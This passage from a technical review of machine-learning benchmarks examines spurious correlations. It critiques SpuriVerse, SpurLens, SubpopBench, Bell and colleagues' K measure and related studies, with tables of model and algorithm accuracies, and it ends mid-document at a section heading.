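Yang and colleagues tested 15 models on the 124 real questions, on the synthetic pictures with the cue, and on 1,240 ordinary questions drawn at random from the same four collections. The table shows eight of the models. The last two columns come from the published version.

| Model | Real questions, first preprint | Real questions, published version | Synthetic pictures with the cue | Ordinary questions |
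|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 33.9% | 35.0% | 41.6% | 77.9% |
| o4-mini | 33.1% | 33.9% | 50.5% | 83.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 37.9% | 33.1% | 45.0% | 80.7% |
| o3 | 29.0% | 31.9% | 50.3% | 85.1% |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 37.1% | 27.1% | 43.3% | 78.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.4% | 25.7% | 41.2% | 76.7% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 37.9% | 25.3% | 29.9% | 73.2% |
| GPT-4o | 15.3% | 17.3% | 47.2% | 82.2% |
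| Guessing | 40.7% | 40.7% | 40.7% | 40.7% |

The abstract of the first preprint gives the best score of a closed model as 37.1%, and the abstract of the published version gives it as 35.0%. The 37.1% is Qwen-VL-Max's score, apparently from a single run, and two open models scored slightly higher in the same table. The 35.0% is the average score of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model, over repeated runs. The published abstract presents this as a closed model's score, although the best closed model in that version, o4-mini, reached 33.9%.

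Qwen-VL-Max lost 10 points and Llama-3.2-11B almost 13, but their scores varied by only about one point between runs, so repeating the runs does not explain all of the change. Something else in the set-up or the models must have changed, and Yang and colleagues do not explain what. The published paper also gives inconsistent scores for Llama-3.2-11B, which got 35.5% on the same questions with a plain prompt in a separate experiment on prompts. With 124 questions, the standard error from the choice of questions alone is about four points. The ranking of the models is therefore unreliable, but every model scored below chance in both versions.

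### Does choosing errors build in the low scores?

The way SpuriVerse selects its real questions plainly lowers GPT-4o's score. GPT-4o had already got every one of them wrong, so it would score 0% if it always repeated its answers. Its 17.3% shows only that some answers changed on a second attempt. On new pictures, its score rises by 30 points, the largest rise of any model.

SpuriVerse selected its questions using GPT-4o's errors, so if the other 14 models' errors were independent of GPT-4o's, the selection would not lower their scores. But all 14 did worse than guessing, so something in these questions leads different models to the same wrong answers. It could be the spurious cue or a wrong answer key, since a search for a strong model's errors also finds questions whose official answer is mistaken. The human reviewers rejected almost nine in ten of the candidates they saw, which should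 have removed most of the questions with mistaken answers.

The synthetic pictures are a better safeguard because their correct answer is part of the description. The best model still reached only 50.5% on them. But these scores are also affected by selection, since the same pictures were used to choose which questions stayed in the benchmark. With ten pictures per scene, a difference of 30 points is three pictures. If a cue had no effect and a model was right half the time with or without it, the model would still show such a difference in 13% of cases, and at least one of three independent models would do so in about 35%. Models that are nearly always right or nearly always wrong would show it by chance less often. Testing on a fresh set of pictures, drawn after the selection, would remove this bias.

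Yang and colleagues attribute the accuracy gap between cue-based and ordinary questions to the cue. The gap is 40 to 65 points for the real questions, but it combines the effect of the cue with the difficulty of the questions, because GPT-4o had answered about 80% of the ordinary ones correctly. A fairer comparison would use pictures of the same scene without the cue. Such pictures exist for every question, but the main results don't include them.

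The SpuriVerse paper acknowledges that relying on GPT-4o may limit the benchmark to cues close to that model's training data, and that only two team members did the human review. It also warns that a high score does not prove a model is free of spurious correlations. A newer model might avoid the cues that misled GPT-4o but rely on others that nobody has looked for.

### Training on some cues and testing on others

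SpuriVerse covers many kinds of cue, which allows an experiment that Waterbirds does not. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned two open models on some kinds of cue and tested them on others. They used 70% of the cues for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing, and repeated the experiment with five different splits. Each test had about 25 real questions.

| Further training on | Llama, real questions | Llama, ordinary questions | Qwen, real questions | Qwen, ordinary questions |
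|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 41.6% | 73.4% | 35.2% | 81.2% |
| Real questions with cues | 59.2% | 66.5% | 45.6% | 81.4% |
| Synthetic pictures with cues | 80.0% | 56.8% | 78.4% | 67.2% |
| Ordinary questions | 48.8% | 71.2% | 34.4% | 79.8% |
| Synthetic and ordinary questions together | 71.2% | 64.7% | 64.8% | 74.5% |

Training on the synthetic set raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on unseen kinds of cue from 35.2% to 78.4%. Practice with the question format cannot explain this, because training on the same number of ordinary questions did not help Qwen and helped Llama-3.2-11B only a little. The models also did not merely adapt to Stable Diffusion's style, since they trained on synthetic pictures and improved on real ones. The synthetic set helped more than the set of real questions, but it was ten times as large, so its size may explain the difference.

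Yang and colleagues suggest that the models learned a general skill of ignoring misleading features, but the training data also allow a simpler rule. In every picture with a cue, the cue points to a wrong answer, so these examples reverse the link between cue and answer rather than balance it. A model could learn to reject whatever answer first seems obvious. If it never gave its old answer, Qwen could score at most 100 − 35.2 = 64.8% on the real questions, and Llama at most 58.4%. Both did much better, so they must have kept many correct answers while changing wrong ones. They may still reject obvious answers too often, which would explain why Qwen lost 14 points on ordinary questions and Llama almost 17.

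In a further experiment, Yang and colleagues replaced between 0% and 100% of the cue-based training examples with ordinary ones while keeping the total constant. As the share of cue-based examples grew, both models did better on unseen cues and worse on ordinary questions. The researchers take this as a sign that models rely partly on shortcuts to answer ordinary questions. That is plausible, because an umbrella usually is good evidence of rain. But the results would look the same if the models had learned to avoid obvious answers too often. Testing the models on the matching pictures without the cue could distinguish the two explanations, since a model that had learned to look more carefully should still get those right.

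The same curve is also weak evidence that the variety of cues matters, because the number of different cues grew along with their share of the training set. Comparing many pictures of a few cues with a few pictures of many cues would test this directly. The held-out cues were new but came from the same six categories as the training cues. The results support some transfer from one misleading object to another, but they do not show that a model trained only on misleading objects would also resist, for example, misleading textures.

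A warning in the prompt had a smaller effect on cue-based questions. When Yang and colleagues told the models to describe possible misleading features before answering, accuracy on the real cue-based questions rose from 16% to 42% for GPT-4o, from 35% to 50% for Llama and from 38% to 52% for Qwen. Accuracy on ordinary questions changed by two points or less.

### SpurLens: proposing cues and measuring their effect

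*SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe et al., 2025) starts from guesses about cues instead of a model's errors. For a given object, such as a fire hydrant, GPT-4 lists up to 32 things that often appear with it, then filters out parts of the object and things that are hard to detect. For each remaining cue, an object detector ranks a large set of photographs by how confidently it finds that cue. The model under test then answers whether a fire hydrant appears in each of the 50 or 100 photographs at each end of the ranking. The cue's effect is the difference in the share of "yes" answers between the two ends, and SpurLens reports the cue with the largest effect.

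The procedure uses photographs with the object and photographs without it. It thus fills in a small class-by-cue table for the test data, with the object present or absent in the rows and the cue present or absent in the columns. The training table remains unknown. These are the average results for COCO, with the strongest cue for each object:

| Model | Recognises the object, with cue | Recognises the object, without cue | Reports an absent object, with cue | Reports an absent object, without cue |
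|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 95.3% | 80.1% | 13.5% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3.5 | 96.9% | 86.4% | 6.8% | 0.3% |
| Llama-3.2 | 95.0% | 80.0% | 18.1% | 3.8% |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 95.6% | 79.6% | 21.8% | 2.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.0% | 67.6% | 11.2% | 1.4% |

Choosing the largest of many differences would produce a gap even if no cue had any effect. To measure this, Hosseini and colleagues ranked the photographs at random 16 times and kept the largest gap. For the four models tested this way, the random gap on COCO was 8 to 11 points, compared with 15 to 20 for the proposed cues. Selection could therefore account for roughly half of the recognition gap. On HardImageNet, a dataset chosen for its strong cues, Qwen2-VL's gap of 5.9 points barely exceeded the 5.3 points from random ranking. The reports of absent objects have no such control, but selection is a less likely explanation for rates that are five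 or more times as high with the cue.

The detector seems reliable enough for this purpose. People agreed with it on about nine in ten photographs, and using human labels instead barely changed the gaps. A more serious difficulty is that SpurLens uses real photographs, and those with and without a street differ in other ways as well. For example, the hydrant may be smaller or partly hidden when it stands somewhere unusual. SpuriVerse controls the scene better but depends on generated pictures.

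Hosseini and colleagues came closer to a controlled test by deleting the parts of the image that contained the object before the model processed them. Qwen2-VL still reported the object in 35% of COCO pictures with the cue and 15% of those without it. Telling a model about the strongest cue did not reliably shrink the recognition gap, whereas warnings helped on SpuriVerse. But the tasks are very different, because SpuriVerse consists of questions that had already misled a model.

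They also tried the older benchmarks without any training. On CelebA, Qwen2-VL recognised 96.6% of blond men, the group on which ordinary classifiers do worst. On Waterbirds, it classified 96% of landbirds correctly on land but only 64% on water. Hosseini and colleagues doubt that such artificial pictures are a fair test for these models. But every bird in Waterbirds is pasted onto its background, so the pasting alone does not explain the 32-point difference between land and water.

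*SPELUNKA* (2026) automates the search further, using captions and language models to find unexpected associations without labelled groups.

### Evidence on newer models

In June 2026 the SpuriVerse project page listed only the 15 models from 2025, so its scores are a poor guide to the strongest models now in use. Qwen3.5, released in February 2026, is the newest of the five models in the SpurLens experiments. It had the smallest recognition gap of the five on COCO, but on a set of 100 ImageNet classes it reported absent objects in 18.8% of pictures with the cue, the highest rate of the five. The version tested has only 9 billion parameters, and Hosseini and colleagues caution that their results cannot be used to rank models, because each model has its own strongest cue.

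Models that score higher on general benchmarks are not necessarily less susceptible to spurious cues. *Causal-HalBench* (2025), which changes the context around objects, found that the newer Qwen2.5-VL can be markedly more susceptible than the older LLaVA-NeXT despite better general scores. It attributes this to larger training sets, but the two models also differ in many other ways. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) covers 194 models from 16 families and 24 training datasets, and concludes that size alone does not solve the problem.

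The wording of a question can also be a cue. The Decoder reports an experiment by Asadi, O'Sullivan, Cao and colleagues, who tested four models, including Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, on questions from six benchmarks without the images. The models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy on average. Guessing accounts for part of that accuracy. Still, a tester who changes only the image will miss any cue in the text.

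### Controlled cues in the post-training of language models

A tester can recover a known table by controlling a later stage of training. Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, did this for post-training, the stage that teaches a pretrained language model to give better responses. Their data consist of preference pairs, each with a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. In one task, the model answers questions about a document, and the cue is an unnecessary date in the chosen response. They tied the cue to either 10% or 90% of the pairs. If the other pairs contain no dates, 100 pairs at the 90% level give this table:

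| | Date | No date |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen response | 90 | 10 |
| Rejected response | 0 | 100 |

The cue-only accuracy is (90 + 100)/200, or 95%, the same as in Waterbirds. At the 10% level it is 55%. But there are no counterexamples, because no rejected response contains a date.

Shuieh and colleagues compared three training methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate the chosen responses. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one, and Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) also uses both good and bad responses. SFT uses only the first row of the table, so the model can learn to add dates but not that dates separate good responses from bad ones. The three methods, three sizes of Llama model, nine cues and two levels gave 162 trained models. The table gives the average accuracy at the 10% level, then at the 90%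 level, for seven of the cues.

| Task and cue | SFT | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, certain common words | 55.1% → 56.7% | 77.5% → 78.1% | 80.2% → 80.7% |
| Arithmetic, answers only from 1 to 5 | 53.8% → 64.3% | 78.7% → 77.9% | 80.0% → 75.1% |
| Documents, a certain keyword | 46.6% → 46.9% | 30.5% → 30.7% | 31.1% → 30.6% |
| Documents, a date | 39.9% → 42.3% | 31.1% → 30.2% | 30.4% → 31.7% |
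| Documents, answer late in the text | 43.9% → 32.0% | 30.5% → 30.1% | 30.2% → 29.0% |
| Documents, always "no answer" | 46.5% → 10.8% | 30.9% → 28.4% | 30.7% → 20.0% |
| Instructions, three-word vocabulary | 38.5% → 32.9% | 40.1% → 37.1% | 38.4% → 39.9% |

For the two remaining cues, both in the instruction task, most models scored close to zero at either level. A stronger cue often made no difference, and SFT's accuracy on arithmetic rose by ten points when most training answers lay between 1 and 5. Scores fell most when most chosen responses were "no answer", because a model that imitates those responses learns to stop answering.

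A model that adds a needless date to a correct answer may still get full marks, so stable accuracy does not show that the model ignored the cue. Shuieh and colleagues conclude that the best method depends on the task, with DPO and KTO relatively robust in arithmetic and SFT stronger on documents. But SFT ran for three passes through the data, while DPO ran for only one, with a learning rate about a seventh as large. DPO's scores on documents stayed between 28% and 31% whatever the cue, so it may have changed the models too little for any cue to matter. The results do not include scores from before post-training, which would help to check this.

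## Whether different designs rank algorithms alike

If every benchmark ranked algorithms in the same order, researchers could use whichever was most convenient. Scores from separate papers cannot show whether they do, because the networks and tuning differ too much. A fair test uses the same procedure to run many algorithms on many datasets. In *Change is Hard*, Yang and colleagues did this with 20 algorithms and 12 datasets, together called SubpopBench, and trained more than 10,000 networks. For each algorithm and dataset, they tried 16 random combinations of settings, then trained networks with the best combination three times.

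### Four kinds of shift

Suppose a picture has core features c and a cue a. Yang and colleagues use Bayes' rule to split the probability of class y into three factors:

P(y | c, a) = [P(c | y) / P(c)] × [P(a | y, c) / P(a | c)] × P(y)

The factor with P(c | y) measures how strongly the core features point to the class, and they assume that it is the same in training and test. The factor for the cue and the factor for the class, P(y), can both change. This gives four kinds of shift:

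- Spurious correlation: in training, a cue is much more common with one class than it is overall. In the test it isn't.
- Attribute imbalance: in training, some cues are much rarer than others within a class. In the test they are equally common.
- Class imbalance: some classes are much rarer than others in training but not in the test.
- Attribute generalisation: some cues never appear with a class in training but do in the test.

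One dataset can combine several of these. Waterbirds has a spurious correlation and both imbalances. By these definitions Spawrious, which is not among the 12 datasets, would combine a spurious correlation with attribute generalisation. In its one-to-one Easy data, for example, bulldogs always stand on dirt in the test images but never in the training images.

The table gives worst-group accuracy for eight of the datasets when the algorithms had no cue labels for training or tuning. The last column gives the highest score among the 16 algorithms compared with ERM. CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR contain chest X-rays, with the patient's race and gender as attributes. MultiNLI is the sentence task in which "never" suggests a contradiction, and ImageNetBG tests a classifier on objects with new backgrounds.

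| Dataset | Kinds of shift | ERM | Best other algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Spurious correlation, both imbalances | 69.1% | 89.0% |
| CelebA | Spurious correlation, class imbalance | 57.6% | 74.1% |
| CheXpert | Both imbalances | 41.7% | 75.8% |
| MetaShift | Spurious correlation | 82.1% | 85.1% |
| MultiNLI | Attribute imbalance | 66.4% | 66.8% |
| MIMIC-CXR | Attribute imbalance | 68.6% | 68.7% |
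| ImageNetBG | Attribute generalisation | 76.8% | 78.2% |
| NICO++ | Both imbalances, attribute generalisation | 35.0% | 38.0% |

The gains are at least 16 points on the first three datasets and at most 3 on the other five. Some of the gain on those five could be luck, because it comes from picking the highest of 16 scores. Yang and colleagues conclude that the algorithms help with spurious correlations and class imbalance, do little for attribute imbalance, and do nothing for attribute generalisation.

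They then balanced the data separately for the layers that compute features and for the final classifier. Balancing it for the classifier improved on ERM by 8.1 under spurious correlation and 11.9 under class imbalance, but made no difference under attribute imbalance. Balancing it for the feature layers helped only under attribute imbalance, by 1.1. Neither helped under attribute generalisation. So the finding from Waterbirds and similar datasets that ERM already learns good enough features does not hold for every kind of shift.

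Last-layer retraining scored 89.0% on Waterbirds, but it learns from the validation images, which in Waterbirds are balanced. It therefore gets data without the spurious link even when no cue labels are supplied. CelebA's validation set keeps the link, and there the same method scored 73.7% without cue labels and 90.4% with them.

The ranking also depends on the score used. On CelebA with cue labels, an algorithm that aligns feature distributions (MMD) had the lowest worst-group accuracy, 24.4%, but the highest worst-class precision, 90.1%, meaning that its predictions of each class were usually right. Last-layer retraining had the highest worst-group accuracy but a worst-class precision of only 63.2%. Yang and colleagues found this trade-off between the two scores on several datasets and warn that it matters in medicine, where false alarms also do harm.

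### MetaShift and NICO++

MetaShift includes several tasks built from photographs sorted by context. Yang and colleagues use one with cats and dogs, in which cats are more often indoors and dogs more often outdoors. Its training set has 2,276 pictures, and even the smallest of the four groups has 196. Their summary statistics imply that guessing from the cue alone would be right about 69% of the time, while always giving the more common answer would be right 57% of the time. Roughly three in ten pictures are counterexamples, compared with one in twenty in Waterbirds.

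NICO++ has 60 classes of objects, plants and animals in six contexts: autumn, dim light, grass, outdoors, rock and water. Each context appears with most of the classes, so knowing the context removes only about 0.16 of the 5.8 bits of uncertainty about the class (the mutual information). Yang and colleagues used combinations of class and context with fewer than 75 pictures only for validation and testing, so the training set lacks some combinations.

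NICO++ pairs classes with contexts very differently from many-to-many Spawrious, although contexts recur across classes in both. In many-to-many Spawrious, a background appears with two breeds in training and rules out the other two, and the test reverses this. A NICO++ context appears with nearly every class, so it rules out few. A low score on NICO++ therefore mostly reflects rare or unseen combinations of class and context, and is weak evidence that the classifier relied on a misleading background.

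### The best method on Waterbirds and its rank on NICO++

Bell and colleagues used the published SubpopBench scores to check whether algorithms that do well on one dataset also do well on another. Worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds and CelebA were only mildly correlated, and those on Waterbirds and NICO++ were negatively correlated. Last-layer retraining was best on Waterbirds but second worst on NICO++. Bell and colleagues rule out the explanation that one of the benchmarks is so easy that it fails to separate the algorithms, since scores varied about equally on both (standard deviations of 6.2 and 5.8 points). They found similar disagreement among the *WILDS* datasets.

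This reversal comes from the results where the algorithms had cue labels. Without cue labels, last-layer retraining scored highest on both datasets, at 89.0% and 38.0%. The labels may have hurt it on NICO++. When it uses the labels, the method balances combinations of class and context instead of 60 classes, and each combination has at most 25 validation pictures to learn from.

NICO++ scores are also fragile. The worst-group score is the lowest of roughly 350, and Yang and colleagues aimed for 50 test pictures in each group. Yet two algorithms scored exactly 33.3% in all three runs, which is impossible with 50 pictures, and another scored exactly 25.0% each time. The groups behind these scores must be smaller, perhaps much smaller, and one or two pictures could then change an algorithm's rank. The benchmarks probably do disagree, but this is less certain than "best on one, second worst on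 the other" suggests.

### Three requirements for a valid benchmark

Bell and colleagues propose that a benchmark for spurious correlations should meet three requirements:

1. ERM failure. A network trained by ERM should do much worse on some groups than on others. They measure this by the standard deviation of its accuracy across groups.
2. Discriminative power. Different algorithms should get different worst-group scores. They measure this by the standard deviation across algorithms.
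3. Convergent validity. A benchmark should agree with similar benchmarks and disagree with dissimilar ones.

Convergent validity requires a measure of similarity. Since mutual information takes no account of the network, they propose a different one, K, which compares two networks on the worst group of the test set:

K = log [ P(correct labels of the worst group | its pictures, reweighted model) / P(correct labels of the worst group | its pictures, ERM model) ]

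Both models use the same kind of network, and the reweighted one is trained so that all groups count equally. A high K means reweighting makes the worst group much easier to classify.

Suppose ERM gives the correct class a probability of 20% on a typical picture from the worst group, and the reweighted model gives it 75%. Then K is log(0.75/0.20), or 1.32, which is the published value for Waterbirds. If the probabilities were 40% for ERM and 25% for the reweighted model, K would be −0.47, the value for NICO++. A negative K means reweighting made the worst group harder to classify.

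The table gives K and the measures for the three requirements. The last column shows how quickly agreement with other benchmarks falls as the difference in K grows, so a higher number is better. Bell and colleagues added two datasets of their own as checks. Citybirds is a copy of Waterbirds with urban and rural backgrounds. In Animals vs. Plants, the cue is the continent the photograph comes from, which a network can hardly detect.

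| Benchmark | K | Spread of ERM across groups | Spread across algorithms | Convergent validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.6 | 13.9 | 0.34 |
| CheXpert | 1.35 | 31.5 | 22.9 | 0.33 |
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.7 | 5.3 | 0.41 |
| Citybirds | 1.32 | 15.6 | 11.0 | 0.41 |
| CivilComments | 1.00 | 19.4 | 8.1 | 0.30 |
| Colored MNIST | 0.80 | 35.7 | 22.5 | 0.24 |
| Animals vs. Plants | 0.22 | 6.5 | 3.0 | −0.01 |
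| MetaShift | 0.18 | 9.8 | 3.0 | 0.15 |
| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 0.03 |
| MultiNLI | −0.15 | 10.8 | 10.9 | −0.04 |

They conclude that ImageNetBG meets none of the requirements, and that MultiNLI and Animals vs. Plants lack convergent validity. They also argue, separately from these requirements, that nobody should use CelebA as a benchmark because its gender label is binary.

### Does K measure the cue?

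K behaved as expected in several checks. It rose when Bell and colleagues strengthened the link between cue and class in Waterbirds and CelebA, and fell when they covered the Waterbirds backgrounds with noise. Adding noise to the birds raised K, since the background became relatively more useful. Computing K with GroupDRO instead of the reweighted model gave almost the same values (correlation 0.97).

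K also depends on factors other than the cue. On CheXpert, Yang and colleagues found almost no mutual information between the attributes and the diagnosis (less than 0.001), yet K is slightly higher there than on Waterbirds. The likely reason is that about 90% of the X-rays have the same label, and weighting by group also corrects this class imbalance. Even when GroupDRO was given only the class labels, it raised worst-group accuracy on CheXpert from 41.7% to 74.7%. CelebA, which has the highest K, also has one common class and one rare one. Comparing the group-weighted model with a class-weighted model instead of ERM would help isolate the effect of the cue.

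ImageNetBG has no background labels, so SubpopBench uses class labels instead. The nine classes are equally common, so weighting by class changes nothing, and the published scores of ERM and reweighting on ImageNetBG are identical. K should therefore be about zero however strongly the backgrounds influence the network.

The figures for convergent validity come from few datasets, and two of these are near copies. Waterbirds and Citybirds have the same K and the same group sizes, so they match closely and agree strongly with each other, which is partly why they share the top score of 0.41.

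### Choosing an algorithm by the nearest benchmark

Bell and colleagues suggest a practical use for K. Someone with a new dataset would calculate its K, find the benchmark with the closest value and use the algorithm that did best there. They compared this with two simpler rules. Averaging over all benchmarks always selects GroupDRO, and averaging over the valid ones always selects group resampling, which draws equally many pictures from each group. These are the worst-group accuracies on eight datasets, including Dollar Street, a collection of household photographs from different world regions:

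| Dataset | GroupDRO | Group resampling | Nearest benchmark | Best algorithm from nearest benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 87.2% | 85.4% | CheXpert | 87.4% |
| CheXpert | 71.8% | 74.2% | Citybirds | 74.0% |
| Citybirds | 89.5% | 88.2% | Waterbirds | 88.5% |
| Colored MNIST | 70.8% | 71.0% | Waterbirds | 71.1% |
| MetaShift | 75.9% | 80.0% | Colored MNIST | 72.3% |
| NICO++ | 33.3% | 35.6% | MetaShift | 35.6% |
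| Waterbirds | 84.8% | 85.6% | Citybirds | 86.7% |
| Dollar Street | 58.7% | 58.8% | NICO++ | 59.3% |

Choosing by the nearest benchmark gave the best result on five of the eight datasets, including a tie on NICO++. The four outright wins were by only 0.1 to 1.1 points, and the largest was on Waterbirds, whose nearest benchmark is a copy of itself. The loss on MetaShift was almost 8 points. Group resampling had the highest average over the eight datasets, at 72.3%, followed by the nearest-benchmark rule at 71.8% and GroupDRO at 71.5%.

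MetaShift consists of real photographs of cats and dogs, but the closest benchmark to it by K is a set of coloured digits. This suggests that K leaves out some differences between datasets. Two datasets can benefit equally from reweighting and still differ in the number of classes, in which combinations of class and cue have no examples, and in how the cue changes at test time.

The more modest recommendation looks safer because group resampling, group reweighting, GroupDRO and CRT (which retrains only the classifier on balanced samples) all had high worst-group accuracy that varied little across benchmarks.

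### K when training has no counterexamples

Bell and colleagues did not test either half of Spawrious, and K would be hard to interpret there. Spawrious has the labelled test pictures from the worst group that the formula needs, but the reweighted model can only give weight to groups in the training set.

In the many-to-many data, every occupied group is the same size, so reweighting changes nothing. The two models would be the same apart from random variation between runs, and K would be zero. This would put many-to-many Spawrious next to ImageNetBG and MetaShift, as if the background hardly mattered, although ERM's accuracy was as low as 47% on one many-to-many test. GroupDRO would not fix this, since the pair-then-breed rule makes no errors in any occupied group.

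In the one-to-one data, pictures on neutral backgrounds would get about 11 times the weight of the others. K could then be positive, but unlike on Waterbirds, it would measure how much those pictures help.

One could replace the reweighted model with a network trained on every breed in every location, since Spawrious includes pictures of all 24 combinations. That version of K would measure how much harm comes from leaving combinations out of training. It would not help anyone choose an algorithm for a new dataset, because someone who had pictures of the missing combinations could train on them.

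### Changing the numbers in a two-by-two table

The datasets in SubpopBench differ in their pictures, classes and sizes as well as their tables, so any of these could cause a change in ranking. *OOD-Chameleon* (Jiang and Teney, 2024) came closer to varying only the table. It resampled existing datasets to set three shares: pictures whose cue matches their class, pictures in a given class, and pictures with a given cue. Together with the total, these shares determine all four cells. With 1,000 pictures, a 90% match and equally common classes and cues, the cells are 450, 50, 50 and 450.

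They made 720 such tasks from CelebA and ran five algorithms on them, always with a balanced test set. On the held-out tasks, with ResNet-18 features, undersampling had the lowest average worst-group error of the five, 49.8%, compared with 57.8% for ERM. Picking the best algorithm for each task in hindsight would have lowered the error to 44.9%, though some of that gain is luck. A small network that chose an algorithm from a description of the dataset, without first training any classifier on it, reached 47.7%. The network also did better than using any one algorithm throughout on tasks built from MetaShift, which it was not trained on.

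A decision tree trained to make the same choice gives some idea of which dataset properties matter. It favours undersampling when the imbalances are severe and data is plentiful. It favours logit adjustment, which requires a wider margin of confidence for rare groups, when the imbalances are large and data is scarce. ERM or oversampling is enough when the imbalances are mild.

Jiang and Teney used the same settings in every run, without tuning. This may understate how well GroupDRO can do, because it needs strong regularisation to work well on Waterbirds. Their tasks also differed in size and in which trait served as the cue. Still, the results are good evidence that the numbers in the table affect which algorithm does best.

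They provide no information about how classes share cues, because every task has two classes and two cues. Three shares cannot describe the four-by-four tables of many-to-many Spawrious, which have 15 free values. Neither this experiment nor those by Yang and colleagues and by Bell and colleagues switched from one-to-one to many-to-many pairing while keeping everything else fixed, so it is still unknown whether that switch alone would change how the algorithms rank.

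### Strong correlations and little data

Most of the rankings above assume plenty of counterexamples, at least for tuning. In April 2026, Delzer and Bender (2026) tested much harsher conditions in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. They built two training tables of 800 pictures for each of four tasks:

| | Symmetric, cue 1 | Symmetric, cue 2 | Asymmetric, cue 1 | Asymmetric, cue 2 |
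|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A | 392 | 8 | 200 | 200 |
| Class B | 8 | 392 | 392 | 8 |

The cue alone predicts the class with 98% accuracy in the symmetric table and 74% in the asymmetric one. The mutual information between class and cue is 0.86 bits in the symmetric table and 0.26 bits in the asymmetric one. The cues in the first four datasets are the brightness of the background behind a small square, the opacity of a watermark on smiling faces, gender in the blond-hair task, and the tint that different hospitals give to tissue samples. A fifth dataset, of ovarian follicles, keeps its natural proportions.

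They trained a ResNet-18 from scratch by ERM on each dataset, then tried to correct it with five methods, including the familiar GroupDRO and last-layer retraining. P-ClArC and RR-ClArC both estimate the direction in the network's features that represents the cue. P-ClArC removes this direction, while RR-ClArC penalises the network for being sensitive to it. The fifth method, counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), uses an image generator to alter each picture until the network's prediction changes. A teacher then judges whether the class has changed too. If it hasn't, CFKD adds the altered picture to the training set with its original label.

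These are the worst-group accuracies when the methods that need cue labels had the true ones:

| Dataset | Before | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | GroupDRO | Last-layer retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 1.8% | 88.3% | 53.6% | 37.3% | 50.3% | 4.8% |
| Squares, asymmetric | 12.0% | 78.0% | 81.0% | 63.0% | 58.8% | 50.0% |
| Smiling, symmetric | 7.3% | 51.2% | 32.6% | 27.6% | 4.8% | 34.1% |
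| Smiling, asymmetric | 1.0% | 84.4% | 65.4% | 14.3% | 42.7% | 1.5% |
| Blond hair, symmetric | 38.2% | 52.1% | 55.8% | 38.8% | 39.4% | 35.8% |
| Blond hair, asymmetric | 40.6% | 67.9% | 66.1% | 55.8% | 43.0% | 41.8% |
| Tissue, symmetric | 9.2% | 45.9% | 68.7% | 62.6% | 53.9% | 23.0% |
| Tissue, asymmetric | 42.1% | 36.2% | 54.9% | 65.3% | 75.6% | 60.5% |
| Follicles | 48.1% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 70.8% |

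CFKD and RR-ClArC have the highest averages, 63% and 61%, compared with 48% for GroupDRO and P-ClArC and 36% for last-layer retraining. But CFKD reduced performance on the worst group in the asymmetric tissue data. In three of the four tasks, the best method differs between the symmetric and asymmetric versions, even though the type of image and the network stay the same. Delzer and Bender see no consistent pattern in which methods suit which table. Some of the changes in the best method may be noise, because each dataset has only one ERM network.

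Last-layer retraining, the best method on Waterbirds, has the lowest score of the five methods on six of the nine datasets. This is largely because Delzer and Bender gave it no held-out pictures, to keep the comparison equal, so it had to reuse 32 training pictures, eight from each group. The network usually classified all of these correctly already, which left almost no loss to reduce. On the follicle data, where it had 93 pictures per group, it achieved the best worst-group score.

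CFKD had its own advantage because its teacher, a network trained on balanced data that stood in for a human expert, gave it information the other methods did not have. Bender is also one of CFKD's developers.

Tuning was unreliable for every method that relied on group accuracy, because each rare group had two validation pictures and its accuracy could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Delzer and Bender also tried to infer cue labels by clustering heat maps of what the network relied on, but got usable labels for only five of the nine datasets. In the blond-hair task, the clusters often matched background colour instead of gender.

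CFKD is the only one of the five methods that could run with both counterexample cells empty. GroupDRO and last-layer retraining, as Delzer and Bender use them, need pictures from every group, and the two ClArC methods need at least one class that appears with both cues. Bender and colleagues had already used CFKD in 2023 on data where cue and class always matched. CFKD still needs a teacher who can recognise the class without the cue, and the teacher has to get that knowledge from outside the training set.

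## Whether the test data penalise reliance on the cue

A test can rank algorithms by robustness only if relying on the cue lowers the score. Colored MNIST and Spawrious meet this requirement because their designers reversed the link between cue and class in the test data. Many other popular benchmarks take their test data from a new source, such as another hospital or another style of drawing, without controlling how the cues relate to the classes there.

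### ERM's success on DomainBed

Each of the seven datasets in DomainBed, the test suite from *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, is divided into domains such as photographs and sketches. Algorithms train on some domains and are tested on another. With careful tuning, ERM did as well as the specialised algorithms. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* reports that ERM's average even beat the average of the best published results for each dataset. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) attributes the gains reported before DomainBed largely to inconsistent evaluation, not to better algorithms.

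That does not explain why algorithms designed to ignore cues have no advantage over ERM. Perhaps cues rarely do harm in realistic data, or perhaps the test data do not penalise their use. Algorithms can also tie because they all fail. On Colored MNIST, one of the seven datasets, the test data do penalise the use of colour, but every algorithm tuned on data resembling the training data failed the test.

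Recent methods score much higher on DomainBed, but Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2025) ask whether the gains come from pretraining rather than from better methods. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, they found that these methods still do poorly on images that the pretrained model did not already match well with their labels.

### Accuracy on the line

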